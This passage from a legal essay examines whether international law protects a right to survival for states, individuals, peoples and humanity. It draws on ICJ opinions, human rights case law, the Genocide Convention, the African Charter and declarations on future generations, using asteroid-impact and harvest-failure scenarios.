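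The Court's survey of nuclear diplomacy includes the assurances that the five recognised nuclear powers gave in 1995 to countries that had renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They undertook to go to the Security Council immediately if anyone attacked such a country with nuclear weapons, and to seek help for it there. The Council welcomed the "intention expressed by certain States" to provide immediate assistance. If every state's right to survival already obliged the others to come to its aid, a nuclear attack would be the clearest case for it, and the assurances would have been largely redundant. The inference isn't conclusive, since governments sometimes restate duties they already have, but the word "intention" suggests that the Council wasn't describing a legal duty.

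A state's right to survival implies that other states must refrain from attacking it. They already owe that duty under the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

### Breaking a rule to survive

When there is no attacker, a state that wants to break a rule to save itself has to rely on the plea of necessity. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the conditions. The act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot invoke necessity if it contributed to the situation, or if the rule it broke excludes the plea.

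Suppose that a volcanic eruption ruins harvests in a grain-exporting country, which then blocks shipments it had promised to a neighbour. A plea of necessity might succeed if the exporter's own people would otherwise starve and the neighbour has full granaries, but it should fail if the neighbour would starve too. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes necessity as a defence for breaching an obligation owed to "a less imperilled State". That also rules out the defence for a government that saves its own country from an asteroid by deflecting it onto another.

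The plea of necessity cannot excuse a breach of *jus cogens*. It generally does not apply in humanitarian law either, according to the ICRC's *Necessity (as a defence)*, because those rules are made for emergencies. A state that had used nuclear weapons unlawfully in war could not rely on necessity for a justification that the 1996 opinion did not provide.

The Court applied these conditions in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part, at Nagymaros, and later abandoned it. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity", arguing among other things that the project endangered Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that a country's natural environment can be an essential interest, but rejected the plea because the dangers were too uncertain in 1989 and Hungary had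 other ways to deal with them, such as adding gravel to the river to stop erosion and treating Budapest's water, even if these cost more. The Court added that a state is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. Koroma had found this safeguard missing from the 1996 opinion.

For slow dangers, the most useful part of the judgment is its reading of "imminent". The Court said that a peril far in the future may count as imminent once it is established that the peril is no less certain and inevitable for being distant. An asteroid twelve years away could therefore qualify once astronomers were sure it would hit, but probably not while they put the chance at one in fifty. Once they were sure, a government that used a nuclear device against the asteroid despite its treaty commitments might have a plausible plea of necessity.

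A successful plea of necessity excuses a breach while the emergency lasts, and the obligation revives when the emergency ends. The state may still owe compensation, as Hungary accepted in its own case. The plea does not oblige other states to help the endangered state. A spacefaring state that declined to launch a rocket would break no rule unless a treaty or other source of law obliged it to launch. If a treaty did oblige it, that state could itself try to plead necessity and keep the rocket to protect its own territory.

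### States that lose their land

Rising seas threaten the existence of low-lying island states, without an armed attack or a single emergency. Under the usual criteria, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. It can lose one of these for a time and still exist. Poland remained a state during the Second World War while its government was in exile in London, and Somalia remained a state in the 1990s without a working central government. But no state has yet lost its whole territory to the sea.

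Several participants in the 2025 climate proceedings asked the International Court of Justice for a "strong presumption" that statehood continues even if a country loses all its land and its population has to leave. The Court said in a single sentence, without giving reasons, that the disappearance of one constituent element of a state "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". This is weaker than a presumption. It also covers the loss of only one element, whereas a submerged country whose citizens had moved to Australia and New Zealand might have lost two, its territory and its population.

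The Court was more definite about the sea around such countries. It held that states which have properly published the limits of their maritime zones under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea do not have to redraw them when the coast recedes. It relied on state practice, including a 2021 declaration by Pacific island governments that African and Caribbean states later supported. A country that keeps its fishing grounds keeps the income from them even as it loses land.

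Some states have gone further by agreement. In the Falepili Union treaty, in force since 2024, Australia recognises that Tuvalu's statehood will continue despite rising seas, and undertakes to help Tuvalu after a major natural disaster if asked. In return, Tuvalu must agree with Australia on any security arrangement it makes with another country. Tuvalu's claim to Australian help comes from a bargain that limits its freedom of action.

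Island states also argued, more ambitiously, that no state may cause the extinction of another. This argument is reasonable, because every state's fundamental right to survival, which the Court recognized in 1996, would mean little if others could lawfully destroy a country slowly with greenhouse gases. But the Court did not adopt such a rule, and it did not include a state's right to survival in the law it identified as most directly relevant.

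The Court instead accepted several narrower points, including that rising seas can affect a state's territorial integrity and its sovereignty over its natural resources. It linked both to the right of self-determination, and said that sea-level rise is "not without consequences" for the exercise of that right. The Court also held that states have a legal obligation to cooperate on sea-level rise, and must work together towards equitable solutions that take account of the rights of affected states and their populations. It based this duty on the interdependence of states and the need for solidarity among peoples.

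A rule against extinguishing states might have added less than it seems. States already have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states, which the Court had also recognised in the 1996 opinion. The disappearance of a country far exceeds that threshold. The rule would differ in its standard, because the duty of prevention requires due diligence, whereas a flat ban on causing extinction could make a state responsible for the outcome. The ban would still cover only dangers that states create, so nobody would owe a threatened country protection from a natural one.

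### Survival pursued alone

Under nuclear deterrence, a state that keeps nuclear weapons to protect its own survival adds to the danger for everyone else and gives its rivals a reason to keep them too. Bedjaoui accepted that a state's right to survival is fundamental, but he thought it "quite foolhardy" to put it above the survival of mankind, because one nuclear strike may lead to others. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, in the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996), argued on legal grounds that if mankind is annihilated, states disappear, and so does the basis of their rights. A right to survival that allows a state to risk this would defeat its own purpose.

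The judges disagreed about whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, but they held unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The Court drew this duty from Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which then had 182 parties. It treated the duty as one to achieve disarmament, but thirty years later nine states still have nuclear weapons. Judge Bedjaoui would have extended the duty to all states under customary law. Judge Fleischhauer, who had defended the nuclear option as a last resort, wrote that the long-run answer could lie only in arms control and better collective security.

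In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary abandoned the project, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube on its own territory so that it could run its half. The Court found that both had acted unlawfully. Here too it told the parties, Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the dispute, to negotiate in good faith.

In both disputes a treaty already bound the states concerned. Without a treaty, a government can do a lot of harm by protecting itself and still break no rule. If an eruption ruined harvests everywhere, an exporter that had promised grain to an equally desperate neighbour could not rely on necessity to withhold it, but an exporter that had made no such promise could lawfully keep its grain.

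## The individual's right to life

Of the four possible holders of a right to survival, individuals have the best-established legal protection. Nearly every state has joined a treaty that protects human life, and courts and expert committees have worked out in some detail what these treaties require. A government must not kill people arbitrarily, and must also protect them from dangers it did not create. However, a state owes these duties to people within its jurisdiction, and most of the people in an asteroid's path would probably live outside that of the few states able to deflect it.

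### Foreseeable threats

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, gives every human being an "inherent right to life". It forbids arbitrary killing and requires the law to protect life. No government may suspend the right, even in a war or other emergency that threatens the whole nation.

The Covenant doesn't specify which dangers the law must protect people from, but the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, has read it broadly. According to its *General comment No. 36* (2019), states must take appropriate measures against all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and a state may breach Article 6 even if the threat never kills anyone. Where private people or companies create the threat, the Committee describes the duty as one of due diligence, which must not burden the state disproportionately.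 Governments should also draw up disaster plans where necessary, for events such as tsunamis, earthquakes, radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks. An asteroid impact would fit easily on this list.

The Committee also says that, under the right to life, governments should notify the other states concerned of natural disasters and emergencies and cooperate with them. Seamone wanted a duty of this kind, and the Committee derives it from a treaty that most states have joined. But it uses "should" here and in its passage on disaster plans, whereas it uses "must" for many other duties. It does not explain how much cooperation is required, so a government that shared its telescope data and attended some meetings could probably claim to have complied. General comments are also not binding in themselves, although courts rely on them and the ICJ quoted this one at length in its climate opinion.

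The Committee took a much firmer position on nuclear weapons than the ICJ had in 1996. The ICJ had held that humanitarian law determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary, so Article 6 did not settle whether states may use such weapons. The Committee considers their threat or use incompatible with respect for the right to life. It adds that states must destroy their stockpiles and guard against accidental use, "all in accordance with their international obligations". Because of that qualification, a nuclear power can reply that it has never accepted an obligation to disarm at once.

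### Children's survival and freedom from hunger

The word "survival" appears in the Convention on the Rights of the Child of 1989, which every UN member except the United States has joined. Under Article 6(2), states must ensure "to the maximum extent possible the survival and development of the child". This is probably the closest any widely ratified treaty comes to stating a right to survival explicitly. The wording had modest origins in the 1980s, when UN agencies used "child survival" for programmes such as immunisation and oral rehydration, which prevent deaths from common diseases. But the text does not exclude disasters, and under the words "to the maximum extent possible", governments that can do more must do more. The Convention protects each child within a state's jurisdiction, so it does not by itself oblige a rich country to keep children alive elsewhere.

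Article 11 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights goes further by recognising everyone's right to be free from hunger. Its parties undertake to act against hunger "individually and through international co-operation", including by ensuring an equitable distribution of world food supplies in relation to need. A grain exporter that has joined the Covenant therefore cannot treat its harvest as a purely domestic matter, even if it has made no separate promise to a starving neighbour.

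It is uncertain how much the exporter must do. In Article 11, the parties describe international cooperation as "based on free consent". Benoit Mayer (2021), in *Climate Change Mitigation as an Obligation Under Human Rights Treaties?*, notes that lawyers have often read such clauses as requiring states to consider accepting help they need, but that it is unclear whether states able to help must do so. The Covenant has no provision on its territorial scope, and the International Court of Justice has suggested that this may be because the rights in it are "essentially territorial". After a global harvest failure, Article 11 would plausibly oblige exporters to negotiate in good faith about food, and perhaps to refrain from obstructing relief. It would hardly oblige them to ship a fixed share of the harvest. The United States, one of the largest exporters, has not joined this Covenant either.

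### What a government must do about a natural hazard

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects life. The European Court of Human Rights' leading case on how it applies to natural disasters is *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), which concerned Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus where mudslides come almost every summer. In 1965 engineers finished a channel to catch the mud, and in early 1999 they added a dam upstream. A mudslide badly damaged the dam on 20 August that year.

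Over the next eleven months officials received four warnings. Ten days after the damage, the Mountain Institute, a state agency that monitors high-altitude hazards, asked for emergency repairs and a warning system. In January 2000 it told the regional prime minister that rebuilding the dam no longer seemed feasible and that observation posts in the mountains were the only way to avoid casualties. In March the head of the district asked for money for emergency work and mentioned possible "record losses". On 7 July the Institute asked for the posts again. Nobody set them up, and the district's budget contained no money for repairs.

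Mud struck the town at about 11 p.m. on 18 July. By morning it had receded and people went home. Residents later said they had seen no barriers or warnings, and that their water, gas and electricity were working again. At 1 p.m. a stronger mudslide destroyed the dam, carried the wreckage into the town and tore away part of a nine-storey block of flats. The official death toll was eight. One of the dead was Vladimir Budayev, who had stayed behind to help his wife's parents escape. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The Russian courts rejected his widow's claim for damages because the mud had come at four times the rate the dam was designed to hold, and they believed nobody could have predicted or stopped it.

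The European judges found that Russia had violated the right to life. They accepted that governments may normally choose their own means of protection, and that courts should not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. They gave this consideration more weight for natural events than for dangerous industries. But officials had known that any mudslide could be devastating with the dam in ruins, and they still "ended up by taking no measures at all" before the disaster. The judges found a second violation because no authority had investigated whether officials were responsible for the deaths.

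Under this ruling, a state can have duties even when a hazard is beyond human control. The judges did not need to decide whether a repaired dam would have held, because officials could at least have posted observers and warned the residents. Similarly, a government that could not stop an asteroid might still have to track it and evacuate people.

The judges applied the duty to natural hazards that are imminent and clearly identifiable, especially recurring ones that strike a particular inhabited area. The mudslides at Tyrnauz fit every part of this description. An undiscovered asteroid fits almost none of it, so a government without a survey telescope would be unlikely to breach the duty by failing to notice one. Once astronomers have calculated where an asteroid will hit, the hazard is clearly identifiable.

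### Dangers that arrive slowly

A case about rising seas tested how early the right to life applies. Ioane Teitiota left Kiribati, a country of low-lying Pacific islands, and sought protection in New Zealand, which deported him in 2015. He complained to the Human Rights Committee that the sea was making his home unliveable by spoiling fresh water and causing violent disputes over land. The Committee rejected his complaint in 2019. It accepted that Kiribati might become uninhabitable, perhaps within 10 to 15 years, but thought this left time for the government to protect or relocate its people with international help. One dissenting member compared the deportation to forcing a drowning person back onto a sinking ship because other passengers were on board.

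In Teitiota's case, the Committee applied the principle that a state may not send a person back to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing that the person's life is at real risk of irreparable harm. Teitiota lost, but in 2025 the International Court of Justice endorsed the principle for dangers that result from climate change.

In *Billy v. Australia*, eight people from the Torres Strait Islands, off Australia's northern coast, brought a complaint against the state whose jurisdiction they lived under. They argued that floods and erosion were destroying their homes and burial grounds. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had been too slow to protect the islands with measures such as sea walls, and had therefore violated the complainants' right to family life and home and their right to enjoy their culture as a minority. A majority found no violation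 of the right to life. As in *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, they reasoned that 10 to 15 years remained in which the state could protect the population, and they also cited the work already under way. Several members dissented.

Both decisions assume that somebody will use the remaining time to reduce the danger. If a danger keeps appearing to be a decade away until it arrives, a claim under Article 6 will be premature for years and then too late. The ICJ's approach to distant but certain perils in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* suits such dangers better. The Committee was applying a different rule from the ICJ, but nothing in Article 6 prevents it from reasoning in the same way.

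The European Court of Human Rights also relied on a right other than the right to life when it held in 2024 that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. An association of older Swiss women worried about heatwaves had brought the case. According to the Court's *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, people have a right to effective protection by their authorities from the serious effects of climate change on their lives, health and quality of life. Wadud (2024) points out that the judges based this on the right to private and family life and decided not to examine the case under Article 2, which protects the right to life, though in her view they still applied a liberal test of foreseeable risk to life. Four individual women who had also applied did not qualify as victims, so only the association could win.

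The International Court of Justice held that climate change may impair the right to life, along with the rights to health, food and housing, and that states must therefore take measures under human rights law, such as cutting emissions, adapting to the effects and regulating private companies. It rejected some states' argument that human rights law creates no separate duty to protect the climate. The court thereby settled that a government owes its own population some protection against slow, human-caused dangers, but left open when it owes the same to people in other countries.

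### Whose lives a state must protect

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to protect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Read literally, the phrase covers only people who meet both conditions, but in 2004 the ICJ read it to include people abroad who are subject to a state's jurisdiction. It reasoned that the drafters had not meant to let states escape their obligations by acting outside their borders. A state must respect the right to life of people in foreign territory its army occupies and of prisoners its police hold abroad. It is much harder to say what a state owes people abroad who are affected only by what it does at home.

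The Inter-American Court of Human Rights interpreted jurisdiction broadly in a 2017 advisory opinion on environmental damage. If an activity in one state harms people in another, those people may fall within the first state's jurisdiction because it controls the source of the harm. The court required a causal link between the act and the harm, and stressed that such cases are exceptional. Mayer reports a comparison with a bullet fired across a border. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the test in 2021, in a complaint by sixteen children about the greenhouse gas emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. It accepted that emissions could bring children in other countries within those states' jurisdiction, but dismissed the complaint because the children had not first gone to the national courts.

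The Human Rights Committee considers that a state has jurisdiction over people whose enjoyment of the right to life is under its power or effective control, including people abroad whom its activities affect directly and foreseeably. The usual test is whether the state controls the person. Control over the person's enjoyment of the right is arguably broader, as Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes.

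European judges have refused to go that far for climate change. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), a group of young people in Portugal complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the climate policies of Portugal and many other states. They were within Portugal's jurisdiction, but their claim against it failed because they had not first tried its courts. Their claims against the other states failed because they were outside those states' jurisdiction. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, the central finding is that a state does not have jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its decisions can affect them. The commentary calls the outcome predictable from earlier cases.

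This caution is reasonable because greenhouse gases from every country affect people in every other. A test based on effects alone would place nearly everyone on Earth within the jurisdiction of every state. The source and victims of a leak from a nuclear plant or laboratory are easier to identify. The European Court of Human Rights expressly confined its decision to climate change, leaving aside more localised cross-border harm. A future applicant poisoned by a plant in a neighbouring country could therefore still ask the Court to adopt something like the Inter-American test.

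### Mayer's narrow duty to cooperate

Mayer's article, written before these climate rulings, starts from the territorial limit. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to protect the right to life. Mayer calculates that the order would lower the country's expected emissions for 2020 by 9 percent, or about 0.03 percent of global emissions. People in the Netherlands would pay for the cuts and gain almost nothing from them. If human rights treaties count only the lives within a state's jurisdiction, its government could protect those lives better by spending the money on adaptation, policing or road safety.

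He considers and rejects three ways around this problem. Extending jurisdiction to everyone affected by emissions would make the treaties' territorial limits meaningless. A "collective obligation" of all states cannot exist, in his view, because only a legal person such as an individual state can owe a duty. Human rights treaties generally do not contain a duty to cooperate for the benefit of people abroad, although general international law does.

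Mayer then proposes an "inward-looking" duty of his own. One country's emissions cuts may do little to protect its people, but cooperation among many countries could do a lot, so he considers cooperation an appropriate measure. A state must therefore cooperate in good faith as far as this can be expected to protect people within its own jurisdiction, assuming that others do the same. At a minimum, it should take part constructively in negotiations. A state with few emissions might instead give technical or financial help abroad.

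One objection is that a government would protect its people best by letting other countries bear the cost. Mayer replies that states must perform treaties in good faith, which rules out taking unfair advantage of others. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies heavily on good faith to turn a duty concerned only with a state's own residents into a duty to pay a fair share towards a common effort.

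John Knox, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and the environment, defends a wider duty. He argues that a state that refuses to cooperate on climate change prevents other states from meeting their duties to their own people, and so fails to perform human rights treaties in good faith. Mayer responds that good faith forbids acts calculated to frustrate a treaty, which emissions are not, and that the affected states can still take appropriate measures at home. The second response is weaker than the first, because the government of an island threatened by rising seas might satisfy its own duty of due diligence with sea walls and evacuation drills, and its people would still lose their country.

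In his master's thesis, *International Human Rights Law and Climate Change*, Wendland (2020) addresses the problem that nobody can trace a particular heatwave to a particular country's emissions. He argues that states must avoid creating risks as far as is reasonable, so a claimant need only show that the emissions added to the risk. This makes causation easier to establish but does not resolve the question of jurisdiction.

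The courts have since departed from Mayer on one point. In the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter and held that each state must do its own share. A government therefore cannot defend inaction by showing that its cuts alone would make no difference at home. The same judges largely agreed with Mayer on jurisdiction when they refused, on the same day, to let the young people in Portugal sue other states over climate change.

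Mayer's duty closely resembles the modest version of Seamone's argument, in which a government that cannot protect its people alone must seek help. It has a better foundation because it follows from treaties that states have ratified rather than from Vattel's theory of the state. But it has the same gap for states whose own people are not at risk. Mayer accepts that a country immune to climate change would owe nothing under this duty, and a spacefaring state outside an asteroid's known path would be in much the same position.

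### Claims at home and abroad

The woman who lives in the path of an asteroid has a substantial claim against her own government if her country has joined the Covenant on civil and political rights. The government must find out what it reasonably can about the object, warn her in time, plan an evacuation within its means, and try to get foreign help if it cannot cope alone. If officials ignored warnings and her relatives died, *Budayeva* suggests that she could also demand an independent investigation, at least in Europe.

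If a person from the impact zone reached a foreign state's territory, that state could not send her back while the danger lasted. But she would have no general right to get there. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a Syrian family's case against Belgium because applying for visas at the Belgian embassy in Beirut had not brought them within Belgium's jurisdiction.

If a foreign government tried to deflect an asteroid and caused it to hit a woman's town, the government's own activity would have harmed her directly. She would have a good case under the test used by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights or the one used by the Human Rights Committee. Her case would be less certain at the European Court of Human Rights, which has not yet decided a case like this.

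The hardest claim would be against a state that could deflect an asteroid and did nothing. The individual's best argument is that a government with the only suitable rocket has power over her enjoyment of the right to life, in the ordinary meaning of those words. The Human Rights Committee came close to accepting an argument like this in 2021. More than 200 people had drowned in the Mediterranean in 2013 after Italy was slow to respond to their distress calls. They were in international waters where Malta was responsible for rescue, but the Committee held that they had been in a special relationship of dependency with Italy, and that Italy had violated their right to life.

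Italy, however, had received the calls, had a naval ship close by and was a party to treaties on rescue at sea. The Committee relied on all three facts, and even so, several members dissented. No treaty requires states to rescue each other's people from asteroids. It would also be difficult to hold the two countries with the largest space programmes to the Covenant. China has signed but never ratified it, and the United States has long argued that it does not apply to people outside American territory.

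## Peoples, humanity and future generations

Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction. A right belonging to a whole people, or to humanity, might not be limited in this way. International law already has one duty that protects whole groups across borders, the duty to prevent genocide.

### The duty to prevent genocide

In *The crime of genocide* (1946), a resolution adopted without a vote, the UN General Assembly described genocide as "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups", just as homicide denies individuals the right to live. The Assembly also asked for a treaty. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide", helped prepare the first draft, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*.

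The UN General Assembly then adopted the Genocide Convention in *Prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide* (1948), and more than 150 states have joined it. The Convention does not mention a right of existence, though the International Court of Justice repeated the phrase in 1951 in explaining the treaty's purpose. It defines genocide as any of five acts, such as killing members of a group, done with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". Governments left out political groups, which the 1946 resolution had mentioned. They also dropped most of the first draft's provisions on cultural genocide, the destruction of a group's language and institutions.

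Article I of the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide as well as punish it. The International Court of Justice (2007) explained what prevention requires when it decided Bosnia's case against Serbia. The case covered atrocities in many parts of Bosnia, but the Court classed only the massacres at Srebrenica as genocide. Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys there in July 1995. The Court found that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been an accomplice to it. But Serbia had to answer for the conduct of the Yugoslav government in Belgrade, which had close political, military and financial links with the killers. The Court held that Belgrade must have known there was a serious risk of genocide and could not show that it had tried to prevent it. Serbia had therefore breached its duty, although the massacre took place outside its territory.

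This duty has several features that Seamone wanted for asteroids. A state must use all means reasonably available to it from the moment it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, even if it is not certain. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. It cannot excuse inaction by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. Under a similar rule for asteroids, a government with a suitable rocket could not refuse to take part on the ground that one rocket was not enough.

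A state must stay within international law when it acts to prevent genocide, so the duty to prevent does not permit it to invade. A state breaches the duty only if someone commits genocide, so a government that ignores clear warnings breaks no rule if no genocide follows. Forlati's *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* points out that the judges confined responsibility to manifest breaches and did not develop the content of the duty as courts usually do with obligations to protect.

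The Court also declined to extend its reasoning to other dangers. It noted that treaties on torture, terrorist bombings and other crimes contain their own duties of prevention, which vary with each treaty's wording. It expressly left open whether states have any general obligation, outside such treaties, to stop others from violating basic norms.

### Why accidents and asteroids fall outside

Intent distinguishes genocide from other mass death. The Genocide Convention condemns the attempt to destroy a group because of what it is. Without the intent requirement, a famine caused by bad farm policy could count as genocide, and so could many wars.

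The duty to prevent genocide depends on the same definition. It arises when there is a serious risk that somebody will commit the crime, and a state performs it by deterring or restraining that person. It therefore does not cover an asteroid impact, which nobody intends. If a laboratory carelessly lets a lethal virus escape, its staff have not committed genocide, however many people die. A government that licensed the laboratory knowing that its safety record was poor would be reckless, but it would not have committed genocide either, because genocide requires the aim of destroying the group.

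Even a plan to kill everyone alive might not qualify as genocide, which requires intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group "as such". In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the prohibition of genocide would be relevant only if their use involved intent towards a group as such. A person who means to kill all human beings arguably also means to destroy every nation, but it is doubtful whether that is enough if the killer does not care which nations they are.

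The Genocide Convention might apply to an asteroid impact in one unlikely case. If a government hid the asteroid's orbital data because it wanted an ethnic group in the impact zone to die, it might be deliberately imposing deadly conditions on that group. Hiding the data to avoid panic or expense would not meet the definition of genocide.

### "All peoples shall have the right to existence"

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 is the clearest treaty on the subject, and every member of the African Union except Morocco has joined it. Article 20 begins, "All peoples shall have the right to existence." The sentence does not limit this right to cases of deliberate destruction, so a people that might die out through drought or rising seas could plausibly invoke it.

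The rest of the article is narrower, and the African Court, which interprets the Charter, classifies it under "Self-determination". It gives peoples the right to choose their political status, and colonised or oppressed peoples the right to free themselves. It also gives all peoples a right to help from the other parties, but only in a "liberation struggle against foreign domination". The drafters therefore knew how to oblige states to help peoples abroad, but did not extend that obligation to natural disasters.

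Litigants have mostly used Article 20 for claims about self-determination, as when a Katangese group sought independence from Zaire in the 1990s. They have sometimes not invoked it even when a people's existence was arguably at stake. The Batwa, an indigenous people, lost their forest in the Democratic Republic of the Congo when the government turned it into the Kahuzi-Biega national park. Their complaint, summarised in the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Decisions on Communications*, invoked ten articles of the Charter, but not Article 20. The Commission also found violations of ten articles, including the right to life, but not of Article 20, according to the *Declaration of the Batwa Indigenous People* (2024).

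Article 20 of the African Charter, which protects peoples' right to existence, is binding, but there is very little case law on what it requires. The African Court may soon clarify it. In May 2025 the Pan African Lawyers Union and dozens of NGOs and lawyers asked the Court for an opinion on states' obligations in the climate crisis, which it should deliver in 2027, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). If the judges held that the right to existence covers slow environmental dangers, Article 20 would become much more important.

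### Survival as a tribal people

Judges in the Americas have developed a right to survival in more detail, although the treaty they interpret defines right-holders as individual human beings. The Saramaka of Suriname, who number roughly 25,000 to 34,000, are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery and founded their own communities in the forest. Suriname let companies log and mine on their land, arguing that all natural resources belonged to the state.

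In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the right to property protects the land and resources that the Saramaka have traditionally used. Without them, the judges wrote, "the very physical and cultural survival of such peoples is at stake". The state may restrict this property, like any other, for a legitimate and proportionate purpose, but not in a way that denies the Saramaka's "survival as a tribal people".

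To protect the Saramaka's survival as a people, Suriname must consult them, give them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have independent experts assess the environmental and social effects before it issues a concession. For large projects with a major impact on their territory, it also needs their free, prior and informed consent. When the Inter-American Court of Human Rights later interpreted its judgment, it explained that "survival" means much more than physical survival. The Saramaka must be able to keep their way of life, their social structure and their relationship with the land.

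This right protects much of what governments had removed from the draft Genocide Convention, and it does not depend on intent, so a ministry that wanted only timber revenue could still violate it. In a 2012 case about the Sarayaku people of Ecuador, the same court treated indigenous peoples themselves, as well as their members, as holders of rights.

The judgment could also matter after a catastrophe. If a government evacuated the Saramaka from an impact zone, it would save their lives, but scattering them among distant cities afterwards might still end them as a people. By analogy with the judgment, the government should at least consult them about where they go and whether they can return.

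However, the duty binds the state in whose territory the people live. The court derived it from the Saramaka's right to property in land that Suriname controlled, and did not address what Brazil or the Netherlands would owe them. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples applies more widely but is soft law. The General Assembly adopted it by 143 votes to 4 in September 2007, and it describes its contents as minimum standards for indigenous peoples' "survival, dignity and well-being".

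### Governments on the future of humankind

No treaty contains an equivalent of Article 20 for humanity as a whole. The nearest text is UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997). Under Article 3, present generations "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". Under Article 5, they should not expose future generations to pollution that may endanger "their health or their existence itself", and under Article 6, scientific progress should not compromise the preservation of the human species.

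This commitment to human survival is legally weak. The preamble refers to a "moral obligation", and the last article calls the contents "ideals". The duties fall on "the present generations", which include everyone alive, so it is unclear what any single state must do. The text refers to the needs and interests of future generations but never to their rights. The omission seems deliberate, since experts meeting in Tenerife in 1994 had drafted a declaration of the human rights of future generations that included a right to the perpetuation of humankind.

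Heads of state and government adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* at the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024, as an annex to resolution 79/1 (UN General Assembly, 2024). Their adoption gives it more political weight than the UNESCO text. Like that text, it protects "needs and interests". Governments pledged to reduce disaster risk and invest in preparing for "future global shocks", but they did not mention human extinction or repeat UNESCO's language about perpetuating humankind.

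In the 2024 Declaration on Future Generations, states only "took note" of a proposal for a special envoy for future generations, a UN formula that expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The General Assembly will review the declaration in its 83rd session, which begins in 2028. The declaration is not binding, and it is poor evidence of custom because states could have recognised a right in it but chose wording that does not.

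### The experts' case for rights

The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) recognise that future generations have rights. According to PILA's *Signatories adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), 58 experts, including current and former UN special rapporteurs, adopted the 36 principles. No state took part as a state. Maastricht University describes the text as an expert opinion, so it is at most a subsidiary means of determining the law.

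Under Principle 5, future generations are entitled to all human rights. States must prevent harm to them where there are reasonable grounds for concern, and the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to take the risk. The listed violations include developing weapons of mass destruction and developing AI systems that threaten the full enjoyment of these rights. Principle 14 extends a state's obligations to situations in which it can exercise "decisive influence" or take measures to realise the rights. A state with the only suitable rocket would clearly have such influence. Principle 14 goes well beyond the case law, since the European Court of Human Rights refused in 2024 to extend jurisdiction even to people abroad whom a state's own emissions harm.

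The experts who adopted the Maastricht Principles describe them as both a clarification of present law and a "progressive interpretation and development" of it, but the text does not identify which parts are which. *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides some 250 pages of useful scholarship, but the principles remain a text adopted by experts, not states.

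Their main legal argument is that no human rights instrument contains a time limit. This is true, but treaty drafters had little reason to exclude people who did not yet exist, and some of the wording suggests that the rights belong to people who already do. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that all human beings "are born free and equal in dignity and rights", and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects individuals within a state's territory and jurisdiction.

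### Intergenerational equity

In 2025 the International Court of Justice avoided the question of whether future generations have rights by treating their interests as a matter of equity, meaning fairness in how a court applies the law. The Court said intergenerational equity expresses the idea that present generations are "trustees of humanity", who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. It called the concept's relevance to climate obligations "undisputable", and cited the 1992 climate convention, whose parties agreed to protect the climate for "present and future generations of humankind".

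The Court then limited the principle's legal effect. Equity guides the interpretation of existing rules and operates *infra legem*, within the limits of the law and without displacing it. States must take the interests of future generations into account when they decide how to carry out their treaty and customary obligations. The Court listed the principle among several guides to interpretation and did not present it as a separate obligation that a state could breach.

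Equity between generations can affect what an existing duty requires in practice. Suppose a government must take due care to stop a waste site from poisoning a river that flows into the next country. If the barrels will start to leak in eighty years, the government must take into account the people who would be harmed then, and may have to pay for better barrels now. But the obligation comes from the duty to prevent pollution. Equity alone could not create a duty to deflect an asteroid.

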